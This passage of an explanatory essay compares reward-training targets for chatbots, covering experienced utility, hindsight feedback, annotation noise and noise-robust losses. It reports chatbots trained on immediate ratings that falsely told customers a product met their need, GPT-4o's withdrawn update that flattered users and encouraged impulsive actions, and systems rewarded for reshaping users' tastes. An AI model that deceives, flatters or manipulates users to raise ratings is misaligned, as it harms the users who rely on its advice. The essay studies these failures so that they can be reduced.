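The total also depends on when the developer stops counting. B leads from the second day to the fourth. But if A's users stayed at 8 a day and B's at 7, A would catch up on day 10 and lead from then on. Under the axioms, the developer adds up the whole outcome, but someone still has to decide when the outcome ends.

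### Cycles disappear, but frames do not

Totals can't form a cycle because they are numbers on a single scale. A reward model can fit them directly with ordinary regression.

This only works if the developer averages the numbers before comparing answers. Suppose three users follow each of three other answers, P, Q and R, with these invented totals:

| Answer | Users' totals | Average |
|---|---|---|
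| P | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Q | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| R | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

If we pick one user of each answer at random, P's user does better than Q's in five of the nine possible pairings, Q's does better than R's in five, and R's does better than P's in five. A developer who converts outcome reports into chosen and rejected responses can therefore create a cycle from data in which the three answers are equally good.

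Framing can affect the ratings themselves. Kahneman and colleagues worried that people who rated their "overall" pleasure during a film might think the question was about its most extreme moment, so they ran a second study in which people ranked the films instead. Ratings also depend on whether people judge episodes separately or together. In a study they cite, people judged someone else's discomfort from a series of ratings taken every five minutes. They thought 2-5-8-4 was much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it is the same series with five more minutes of discomfort. People who choose between a long and a short series side by side almost never make this mistake.

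When episodes are equally long, a change of wording can reverse their order only if it affects the ratings of some answers more than others. In the invented data, A's total is 6 points above C's, or 1.5 points a day, so the order would reverse if a question's wording raised C's ratings by more than 1.5 points a day relative to A's. Asking the same questions at the same times for every answer removes the most obvious causes of such uneven effects, but users who received a warm answer might still respond differently to a question about "support".

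### Showing evaluators the outcome first

*RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested what happens to a language model when its evaluators see the consequences before they give feedback.

Their argument begins with what an evaluator must do at the end of a conversation. If the consequences are still to come, the evaluator has to predict them, and the chatbot may have influenced the prediction. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as what a product can do, and $U(s)$ the value to the customer of acting in that state. Feedback before the outcome approximates the first of these averages, and feedback afterwards the second:

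$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)].$$

Here $b$ is what the customer believes after the conversation, and $P$ is what a simulation of the world predicts without reading the conversation. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of meeting the customer's need, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected value is −0.8. A chatbot that convinces the customer that the chance is 90% raises the expected value under $b$ to +0.8 but doesn't change the expected value under $P$. Training on immediate feedback therefore rewards the false claim. If the chatbot is trained on the simulation's predictions instead, it gains nothing by lying to the customer, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

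The researchers built three settings in which a chatbot advises a customer: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each setting has ten categories, such as televisions or laptops. In each conversation the customer chooses one of three options or none. Each option has a price and eight features, and for each feature the chatbot's information is positive, negative or missing. The customer needs one particular feature but can't see which options have it, so they have to ask the chatbot.

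They score the result with a formula they call true utility:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer chooses nothing,}\\ -1 & \text{if the option lacks the required feature,}\\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price that meets the requirement}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In one example, the customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have it, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 0.77. Option B costs $1,010, and the chatbots have no information about its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The one trained with hindsight recommended C.

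The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback. In each comparison, the simulated customer chose which of two shops had given more satisfactory service. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested on another 1,200 examples. The researchers trained some chatbots through a reward model and others with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

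The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop. Both measures run from −1 to 1. Under "partial hindsight", the customer learns only whether the purchased item has the required feature.

| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
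| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. As training went on, their ratings rose while their utility fell. Training on hindsight feedback made utility positive but lowered satisfaction considerably, so a company that judged the two chatbots by their ratings would pick the one that left customers worse off. The pattern was similar in the restaurant and course settings, where immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and reduced utility.

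Simulating the outcomes helped even when the simulation was poor. Training through a reward model gave a utility of 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, compared with 0.18 when the model ten times its size simulated them.

### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

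| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed between the two chatbots. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings had no significant correlation with how well those people did. This is good evidence that satisfaction at the end of a conversation can poorly predict its consequences, at least when the customer can't check what the chatbot claims.

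However, true utility in this study measures whether a purchase meets a requirement at a low price. It differs from experienced utility because nobody reported how they felt while using a television. The participants also had nothing at stake, since the researchers assigned the requirements and the purchases were imaginary. The second rating came within minutes and was a judgement about the service, which is closer to remembered utility than to total experienced utility.

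Simulated evaluators also provided all the feedback used for training. The researchers checked Llama-3.1-70B against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. In all ten, it agreed with the majority about which shop was better, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and it is easy to predict what people will say about a shop when one feature decides everything. It would be much harder to simulate how someone feels a month after taking advice about a job or a marriage.

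The researchers illustrate a weakness of partial hindsight with a customer shopping for a dishwasher, who needs adjustable racks and wants the lowest price. Option A has them for $950 and option B for $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A, which scores 0.81. A customer who sees only how A turned out never learns that B has the racks too, so training does little to reward the chatbot for saying so. Showing the evaluator the outcomes of all three options would correct this, but in real life people don't see the outcomes of options they didn't choose.

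Hindsight feedback can still contain preference cycles. The simulated customers compared two shops at a time, and such comparisons can be intransitive even when the customer knows how each purchase turned out.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A commercial product has shown a similar problem with immediate feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model was too sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

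Willison, a software developer, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quote the post's partial explanation. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that before the release some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users rated it well in trials against the old version, and OpenAI went ahead.

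The episode fits the pattern in the simulated shop, but it is weaker evidence about the cause because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have contributed together. OpenAI's posts don't include a measure of how users fared afterwards.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would revise its feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with advice that disappoints people within a few weeks. But the target is still satisfaction, and a user who has come to rely on a chatbot's praise may stay satisfied for a long time.

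### Do order and timing matter?

The case for using a sum depends on the axioms, and Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, questions two of their consequences. One is separability, which means that each moment adds the same amount whatever comes before or after it. In his example, John plays football (utility 6) and then drinks a beer (7), for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he enjoys it less (5) and running on a full stomach is unpleasant (−3), for a total of 2, so the order seems to matter.

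Kahneman and colleagues have a good reply, which is that the axioms apply to moments of experience, not to events. Moving the beer changes how John feels. The new ratings include that change, so their sum correctly favours playing football first.

Mitrouchev argues that separability is plausible only when episodes are far enough apart not to affect each other, and *Back to Kahneman* warns that such episodes may be hard to find. People often ask a chatbot several questions a day, so one episode may affect the next. If bad buying advice makes someone distrust a later answer about their health, a four-day record of the purchase misses part of the harm.

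Mitrouchev also criticizes time neutrality, which gives every moment the same weight whenever it occurs. A's four days of 4, 4, 6 and 8 have the same total as 8, 6, 4 and 4, but many people would rather have days that get better. He suggests people may have personal reasons for giving some times more weight. For example, someone might care more about a pleasant evening at home than about an equally intense hour at work.

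His paper also sets out the best-known defence of neutrality, by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, but the day of the week gives him no reason to. Parfit thinks it equally arbitrary to care less about pain because it is more than a year away. But he accepts that someone can have a reason to choose the greater pain, such as wanting to become tougher. A developer can therefore weight times equally by default and depart from this when users give a reason.

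Discounting, which gives later days less weight, would have to be extreme to change the result in the invented data. If each day counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the day before, C beats B only when

$$9+3\gamma+2\gamma^2+2\gamma^3 > 7(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3),$$

which requires $\gamma$ to be below about 0.325. Each day would have to matter less than a third as much as the previous one.

### What if memories are what matter?

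Kahneman later lost confidence in the programme. Mitrouchev quotes a 2018 interview in which Kahneman said that most people want to be satisfied with the story they tell about their lives, rather than happy from moment to moment. On this view, the students who repeated the longer cold-water trial may not have made a mistake, because they chose the experience that left the better memory. A might then be the best answer in the invented example.

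One reply is that the sum can already include the effects of memories, since a good memory that makes later days more pleasant raises the ratings for those days. A developer who believes that A leaves better memories than B should collect ratings for longer and check whether A's users are happier in the following weeks. Daily ratings cannot settle the remaining disagreement, which is about memories that people value but that don't make them feel any better.

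Mitrouchev goes further and argues that if memories matter and people choose what they remember as best, their choices may be an acceptable guide to welfare. He adds that the evidence for a gap between choices and experience is weaker than it seems, citing a study of British households in which most people's choices were consistent with maximising their reported well-being.

This argument may work for a person choosing whether to repeat a holiday. It doesn't support using annotators' labels, because an annotator who compares A with C has no memory of following either answer. The shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues also lacked that experience when they gave their first ratings.

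### Ends that are not experiences

People want things other than good experiences. Mitrouchev recalls Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give someone any experience they liked. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

Many requests to a chatbot have aims of this sort. Someone who asks which charity saves the most lives wants those lives saved, and their own ratings over the next four days are almost no evidence of whether that happened. Someone who asks for harsh criticism of their novel may feel miserable for a week but write a better book as a result. A developer who trained on daily mood for these requests would teach the model to recommend charities that make donors feel good and to praise bad novels.

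Kahneman and colleagues don't claim that their measure suits such requests. The developer could instead record whether the user achieved the goal, as Liang and colleagues' formula does for shopping, where it is easy to check whether a television has the right resolution.

Another objection is that people's choices deserve respect, and a user may want the warm answer even though the balanced one would give them a better week. Kahneman and colleagues say their results show only that one common argument against paternalism, that people know what is good for them, is weaker than many economists assume, not that paternalism is justified. The value of freedom and the danger of abuse are better arguments against it. They apply less strongly to a chatbot that gives balanced advice and lets the user decide than to one that withholds the other options.

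### Collecting reports from people who live with the answer

A rating given on the fourth day reflects the weather, work and family as well as the purchase. As with frames, the developer can separate these influences by randomly assigning answers to users, although this takes many more users than comparing two texts.

The comparison should include everyone who received an answer. The invented table covers only users who followed the advice, and a blunt answer might persuade fewer people, or different people, to buy than an enthusiastic one would. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving people who buy nothing a score of 0. A developer also has to follow up with users who stop replying, since those with the worst experience may be the first to leave.

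Waiting for outcomes slows training. Asking annotators to predict them would be faster, but Kahneman and colleagues give reasons to be cautious about such predictions. In two experiments, people couldn't predict how their own liking for ice cream, yoghurt or music would change over a week of repeated exposure. People also underestimate how much others adapt to serious injury or a lottery win. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) add that people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time. An annotator judging buying advice may therefore overestimate how much the purchase will matter to the buyer, who will spend most of the week thinking about other things.

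Observers do better when they can watch the consequences. In the colonoscopy research, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every 60 seconds, and the peak-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later evaluations. So annotators could perhaps judge an outcome from a user's diary or a realistic simulation. They would need to rate it day by day, because doctors who judged a whole procedure at once ignored its length, just as patients did.

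If the developer can ask users only once, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an experience lasted and how good it was on average. A user of answer C who remembers one exciting day might then also report three bad days.

### When the system changes what people enjoy

People learn to like coffee and chilli peppers through experience, and they may learn to like whatever a chatbot gives them. Suppose a user rates a day of frank advice at 6 and a day of flattery at 5. After a month of flattery, the user rates flattery at 8 and frank advice at 3. Over a long enough period, the chatbot gets a higher total rating by spending a month changing the user's taste than by giving the advice the user originally preferred.

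Carroll and colleagues show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want. They compare eight definitions of what an AI system should aim for when preferences can change. Each one either allows some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

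A developer who uses experienced utility adds up how each day felt, and so doesn't have to choose between the user's earlier and later preferences. But this means approving of any influence that makes people feel better, including one that lowers their expectations until they are content with very little.

One defence is to reward the system only for consequences within a short period, which reduces its incentive to change the user. Carroll and colleagues regard shortening this period as a partial remedy. But it conflicts with the reason for waiting to collect feedback, since C looks best on the first day and its faults appear only later. A developer could instead keep the longer period and ask users in advance which changes they would accept. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for opera but object to acquiring one for flattery. These answers are also preferences, so they too can depend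 on framing.

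## What annotation noise does to each target

The simplest kind of annotation noise is a slip, where an annotator prefers one response but the label records the other. Suppose slips occur independently with probability $e$ for each label. The main example uses $e = 0.2$.

That rate is realistic. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot responses to their own questions, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons and favoured the same response 68% of the time. Flipping each answer independently with 20% probability would produce the same 32% disagreement. The true rate may be lower, because a switch to "about the same" counted as a disagreement and some people may have changed their minds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

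### Revealed choice with equal noise on every pair

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators choose $y$ over $y'$. A label favours $y$ if the annotator chose $y$ and the label did not flip, or chose $y'$ and it did. The recorded share is therefore

$$p' = (1-e)p + e(1-p).$$

The margin, originally $2p-1$, becomes

$$2p'-1 = 2p-1-4ep+2e = (1-2e)(2p-1).$$

Flips at rate $e$ multiply every margin by $1-2e$. At 20%, each margin shrinks to 60% of its original size.

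| "Keep" frame (invented data) | No flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 56% |
| B over C | 60% | 56% |
| C over A | 70% | 62% |
| Borda scores of A, B, C | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.47, 0.50, 0.53 |
| Nash policy for A, B, C | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| Fitted scores of A, B, C | −0.134, 0, 0.134 | −0.080, 0, 0.080 |

The Borda order stays the same because a response's Borda score is ½ plus half its average margin, so every score moves towards ½ by the same proportion. The Nash policy also stays the same, since it depends only on the relative sizes of the margins.

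With unlimited data, the labels preserve the order, but the share favoring A over B converges on 56% instead of the original 60%. If the developer takes revealed choice to mean whatever annotators record, 56% is correct. If misclicks don't count as choices, the developer can estimate the error rate $e$ from repeated comparisons and recover the original share from the recorded share $p'$ as $(p'-e)/(1-2e)$.

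The shrinkage also affects the trained language model. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the original gap between C and A multiplies the model's odds of writing C instead of A by about 15, while the smaller gap multiplies them by about 5.

With limited data, noise makes the order less certain. If the developer collects 100 labels for each pair, C's Borda score comes out above A's about 96% of the time without flips and 84% of the time with them. To have an 80% chance of showing that A beats B at the 5% significance level, the developer needs 194 labels without flips and 543 with them. The increase is about $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times because flips shrink the margin to 0.6 of its original size, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the margin.

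Pukdee and colleagues likewise identify the margin and connectivity as the two factors that determine how many comparisons a reward model needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which random choice made 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend from the noiseless experiment persisted, although the paper's theory predicts it only with more comparisons.

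Equal noise can still change the order of fitted scores if the developer compares some pairs and not others. Flips multiply margins by a constant, but they shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. In another invented example, the developer compares only three pairs. X beats Z 98.5% of the time, while Y beats W and W beats Z 88% of the time each. Without flips, the fitted scores put X 4.18 above Z and Y 3.98 above Z. With 20% flips, X is 1.33 above Z and Y is 1.97 above Z, so Y overtakes X. This doesn't happen if the developer compares every pair equally often, because the fitted order then follows the Borda order.

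### Noise that differs between pairs

Annotators probably make mistakes more often on some pairs than on others. In the three-day retest, people repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences but only 58.6% of their slight ones. If independent flips caused all the disagreement, the flip rates would be about 15% and 29%. The retest had only 75 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible that people make more mistakes when their preference is slight. The researchers therefore trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences.

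Suppose that labels are flipped only when A is compared with C in the "keep" frame, and that this happens 40% of the time. Annotators might find this pair hardest to compare because one answer is blunt and the other is long and warm. The margin shrinks from 0.4 to 0.08, so the labels favour C by 54% to 46%.

| "Keep" frame (invented data) | No flips | 40% flips on A against C only |
|---|---|---|
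| Borda scores of A, B, C | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.53, 0.50, 0.47 |
| Nash policy for A, B, C | 25%, 50%, 25% | 42%, 17%, 42% |

The winner changes from C to A, although no annotator's preference has changed and most labels still favour C over A. The three Borda scores tie when the flip rate on this pair is 25%, so any higher rate makes A the winner. Collecting more labels would make the developer more certain of the wrong order.

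*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates noisy judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, and flips them more often when the two are similar in strength. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) instead lets noise vary between annotators. In one version, an annotator sometimes labels at random and otherwise labels properly. Someone who guesses 40% of the time has a flip rate of 20%, because half the guesses are right by chance. If the developer assigns pairs to annotators at random, the differences between annotators average out to the same flip rate on every pair. But if the least careful annotators receive most of the A–C comparisons, those differences produce the problem in the table.

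### Why a score can't separate weak preferences from noisy ones

A developer who sees that 54% of labels favour C over A can explain them in several ways:

| Share who prefer C (invented) | Flip rate | Labels favouring C |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0% | 54% |
| 60% | 30% | 54% |
| 70% | 40% | 54% |

A Bradley-Terry model gives C a lead of 0.16 in all three cases. The score gap depends on both how strong the preference is and how reliable the labels are, and a single percentage isn't enough to separate the two.

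Economists call this a problem of scale. They often model a choice as a difference in value plus a random error. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) shows that dividing both the value and the error by the same number leaves every choice unchanged, so we can't tell from the choices how large either one is. According to *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026), the usual solution is to fix the scale of the error by convention. This is harmless if errors are equally large on every pair, because it only sets the units of the scores. But if A against C is noisier than the other pairs, the extra noise makes the preference between A and C look weaker than it is.

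Extra information, such as response times, can help. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks each group from the fastest choice to the slowest. It then trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps. Comparing times only within a group avoids treating a slow reader as someone with weak preferences. In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry model to reach the same performance.

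The simulated annotators chose faster when their preferences were stronger. Real annotators also choose quickly when they are careless, and the method would then give the least reliable labels the largest gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues also use agreement between annotators as a signal, but agreement falls both when preferences are weak and when labels are noisy, so it doesn't solve the problem in the table.

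### True preference and the cost of one slip

Noise does the most damage to Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation, in which a single contrary choice leaves two options unranked. Suppose an annotator prefers C in every frame but picks the other option by mistake 10% of the time. The chance that 20 repeated choices all favour C is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. With 50 repeats, it is 0.5%. Collecting more labels therefore makes this relation less likely to rank the options, even though it makes the order clearer for revealed choice.

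The developer can avoid this by taking the majority of an annotator's repeated choices in each frame and applying the relation to the majorities. With 20 repeats and a 10% slip rate, the chance that the majority fails to favour C is less than one in 100,000. This assumes that the rarer choices are mistakes, which the developer can't tell from the choices alone. Bernheim and Rangel allow evaluators to disregard choices made in suspect situations, but random slips happen in the same situations as correct choices, so excluding situations doesn't remove them.

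Slips also distort Goldin and Reck's method, which estimates how many people follow the frame. The direction of the error depends on how the developer collects the labels. The table compares two designs, using the invented division of annotators from earlier with 20% flips added. In one design, separate groups label A against C in each frame. In the other, the same people label the pair in both frames.

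| Invented data | Without slips | Separate groups, 20% flips | Same people, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently choose C | 35% | 41% | 29% |
| Consistently choose A | 30% | 38% | 26% |
| Follow the frame | 35% | 21% | 33% |
| Go against the frame | 0% | 0% (assumed) | 12% |

When the same people label both frames, labeling errors can look like framing effects. An annotator whose preference doesn't depend on the frame still gives conflicting labels 32% of the time, and half of these conflicts look like following the frame while the other half look like going against it. Errors therefore raise the share of annotators whose choice seems to depend on the frame from 35% to 45%. This includes 12% of all annotators who seem to go against the frame, although nobody actually does. A developer might wrongly conclude that the frame shifts people's preferences in both directions.

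With separate groups, flips move both frames' percentages towards 50% and make the framing effect look smaller. This narrows the bounds on the share who prefer C from 35–70% to 41–62%, so the method looks more precise even though the true share could now lie outside the bounds. To correct this, the developer can repeat comparisons within each frame to estimate the flip rate, then undo the shrinkage before calculating the bounds.

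Noise also complicates the test in which some annotators get extra time. With more time, annotators might make fewer slips, which would widen the gap between the frames, but they might also be less influenced by the frame, which would narrow it. These effects could cancel out, and the developer could wrongly conclude that extra time makes no difference.

More labels don't reduce bias, whatever the design. Suppose only 35% of annotators truly prefer C, as the "discard" frame suggests, and the word "keep" raises this to 70%. With 100 labels from the "keep" frame, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 79%. With 10,000 labels, it narrows to between 69.1% and 70.9%, but it is still centered on 70% instead of the true 35%.

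### Rating error and memory error

Flipped labels pull every percentage towards 50%, but errors in the ratings used for experienced utility cancel if they are too high and too low by the same amount on average. A reward model that fits the average rating by regression then has the same target with or without the errors. The exception is a rating near the end of the scale, because a user who would give C's first day a 9 out of 10 has more room to err downwards than upwards.

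In the invented data, users of B have an average daily rating of 7 and users of A have 5.5. Suppose each user's four-day average varies between people with a standard deviation of 3. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of users for each answer is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 3^2}{(7-5.5)^2} \approx 63.$$

The same calculation gives 63 users per answer for A against C and 16 for B against C, because the averages of B and C are twice as far apart.

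Most of this variation probably comes from differences between people's lives, not from careless ratings. If a single day's rating error had a standard deviation of 2, averaging over four days would reduce it to 1. Perfect ratings would lower the required number of users only from 63 to 56. Recruiting more users helps more than asking the same users for more careful reports.

A developer who turns the ratings into chosen and rejected responses needs more users, because each comparison discards the size of the difference. If users' averages follow a normal distribution, a random user of B does better than a random user of A 64% of the time. Detecting this majority takes about 100 users per answer.

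Memory error doesn't cancel out across users. Under the peak-end rule, users who look back will rate A at 8 and B at 7, which reverses the order of the daily averages. With the same standard deviation and about 142 users per answer, a survey at the end would have an 80% chance of showing that A is significantly better, and a larger survey would be even more likely to show this. Memory error is harmless only if it shifts every answer's rating by the same amount, but the peak-end rule raises A by 2.5 points, C by 1.5 and B not at all.

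### Annotators who don't notice a swapped choice

The calculations so far assume that annotators have a judgement and sometimes record it wrongly. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) challenges that assumption with an experiment on choice blindness, people's failure to notice when someone replaces their choice with the option they rejected.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a page displayed the selected response and asked them to explain why it was better. On four trials per person, the page displayed the rejected response instead. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

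Wu sorted the 200 explanations by which response they described:

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 9% |
| Described the response the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 21% |
| Too vague to match either response | 35.5% |

The 91% is not a flip rate, because participants made their choices before the swap and an ordinary labelling system would have recorded them correctly. The page also showed only one response, so participants couldn't compare it with the other. About a third of the explanations still matched the original choice, which suggests many people remembered something about it. The strongest evidence that people invented reasons comes from the 21% who praised details of the response they had rejected.

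The experiment matters most to a developer who targets true preference. Asking annotators why they chose a response, or whether they stand by it, now seems a weaker check, because some people will sincerely defend a choice they never made. The experiment matters less to a developer who targets revealed choice, because the original choice is the data.

AI judges are not a simple replacement for human annotators. Wu matter-of-factly told 15 language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. When the conversation contained only the model's choice and not its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter openly disagreed with the models' choices, the median acceptance rate across 13 models was 91.4%.

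### What corrupted labels do to a trained reward model

Wu then tested how DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with two billion, respond as reward models to known amounts of noise by reversing a random share of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF. The reward signal was the average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses in a test set with its original labels. This gap halved when 16.3% of the training labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

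Accuracy changed little. DeBERTa's fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. Wu warns that a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the damage.

The factor $1-2e$ explains most of this pattern. Random flips shrink margins without changing their direction, and accuracy depends only on direction. The formula predicts that the score gap will halve at a flip rate of 25% for close pairs and about 15% for a pair on which 95% of annotators agree. DeBERTa's result falls within this range, but Gemma's is higher than the formula predicts for a model that fits the label frequencies.

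Stable accuracy is therefore partly good news for a developer who needs only the ranking, but noise also makes other patterns in the data more influential. The correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while reversing those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. With the small-gap pairs reversed, DeBERTa disagreed with the model trained on the original labels on about 40% of test pairs, almost as many as after reversing half of all labels at random. With the large-gap pairs reversed, it disagreed on about 23%.

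This supports the concern that which labels are wrong matters more than how many are. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. This is a little surprising, since the standard loss pushes hardest against scores that confidently contradict a label, and reversing the clearest pairs creates many such contradictions. The experiment also reversed every label in the selected group, which is closer to a bias against one kind of pair than to random errors that would leave some labels correct.

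The final test measured how label corruption affects best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the best of $N$ responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and DeBERTa reward models trained with different amounts of corruption picked the best of the first $N$. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored each pick. Choosing from 64 responses improved that score by 0.335 when the labels were intact. The improvement shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero with half the labels reversed, as expected when the labels contain no information.

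Every corrupted model still gave its own picks higher scores as $N$ increased. The highest of $N$ scores tends to rise with $N$ even if the scores are meaningless, so a rising reward isn't evidence of improvement. The test can't reveal a bias in the original labels, because the judge learned from them too.

### Losses that correct for flipped labels

Several methods change the training loss to undo the effects of noise. Most build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They differ in what they assume about the errors and the target.

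| Method | Assumption about errors | Target it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | Known flip rate, the same on every pair | Revealed choice without random slips |
| Symmetric losses | Flip rates below 50% | True preference, as a ranking that majorities follow |
| Flipping-aware DPO | Features of a pair predict its flip rate | True preference, as Bradley-Terry scores |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | Most labels are right | True preference, as Bradley-Terry scores |

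These versions of true preference treat a label as correct if it matches what the annotator would choose without a flip, so a framing effect that sways most annotators remains part of the preference. None of the methods uses information about experienced utility.

Robust DPO subtracts the expected contribution of wrong labels. Let $L_+$ be the loss if the label is right and $L_-$ the loss if it is reversed. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the corrected loss is

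$$\frac{(1-e)L_+ - eL_-}{1-2e}.$$

If the label flips, $L_+$ and $L_-$ change places. Averaging over both cases gives

$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)L_+-eL_-\big]+e\big[(1-e)L_--eL_+\big]}{1-2e} = L_+,$$

so the correction is exact on average. Applied to the invented labels with 20% flips, it would restore 60%, 60% and 70%, including the cycle. It can't restore the information lost to noise, however, so the developer still needs about 2.8 times as many labels.

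Symmetric losses don't require the developer to know the flip rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is always the same number $K$, where $z$ is the score gap in favour of the chosen response. With flips, the average loss becomes

$$(1-e)\ell(z)+e\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\ell(z)+eK.$$

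This has its minimum in the same place for any $e$ below 50%. The guarantee doesn't cover an annotator who always prefers one company's responses, because that annotator's error rate is 100% when the other company's response is better.

As with training on majority verdicts, the scores no longer reflect how often people choose each response. Nishimori and colleagues also assume that every majority agrees with one true ranking, which rules out cycles. With the invented "keep" data, a typical symmetric loss would favour the orders that match the most labels, B-C-A and C-A-B, over the Borda order, so a developer who changes the loss to cope with noise may also change the winner.

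In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let the flip rate vary by pair. They assume that annotators' intended choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that outside factors such as distraction then corrupt some labels. A small model predicts each pair's flip rate from features such as the responses' length and how predictable their text is, while the language model learns the preferences. In a test on Pythia-1B, a small language model, with 40% of labels reversed, the method predicted 70.8% of clean test comparisons correctly, compared with 54.1% for the next best method.

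The simulated errors were unusually easy to find. Xu and colleagues reversed a label whenever a formula based on features of the pair exceeded a threshold, so a model that learned the formula could undo the reversals. Annotators' real mistakes are less predictable. The method also assumes that intended preferences fit a single set of scores, so it must treat any real preference cycle as label corruption.

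*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates how far to trust each label. A weight of 1 means full trust, ½ means the label carries no information, and 0 means the method reverses it. These weights depend on how strongly a label contradicts the model being trained, whereas the varying rationality parameter relied on an AI judge. When majority preferences form a cycle, any set of scores must contradict at least one of them, so the method could come to distrust labels that annotators meant.

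One label per pair puts a strict limit on such methods. If a label has an even chance of being flipped, and the developer knows the true score gap $d$, the best possible guess about whether it flipped is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}},$$

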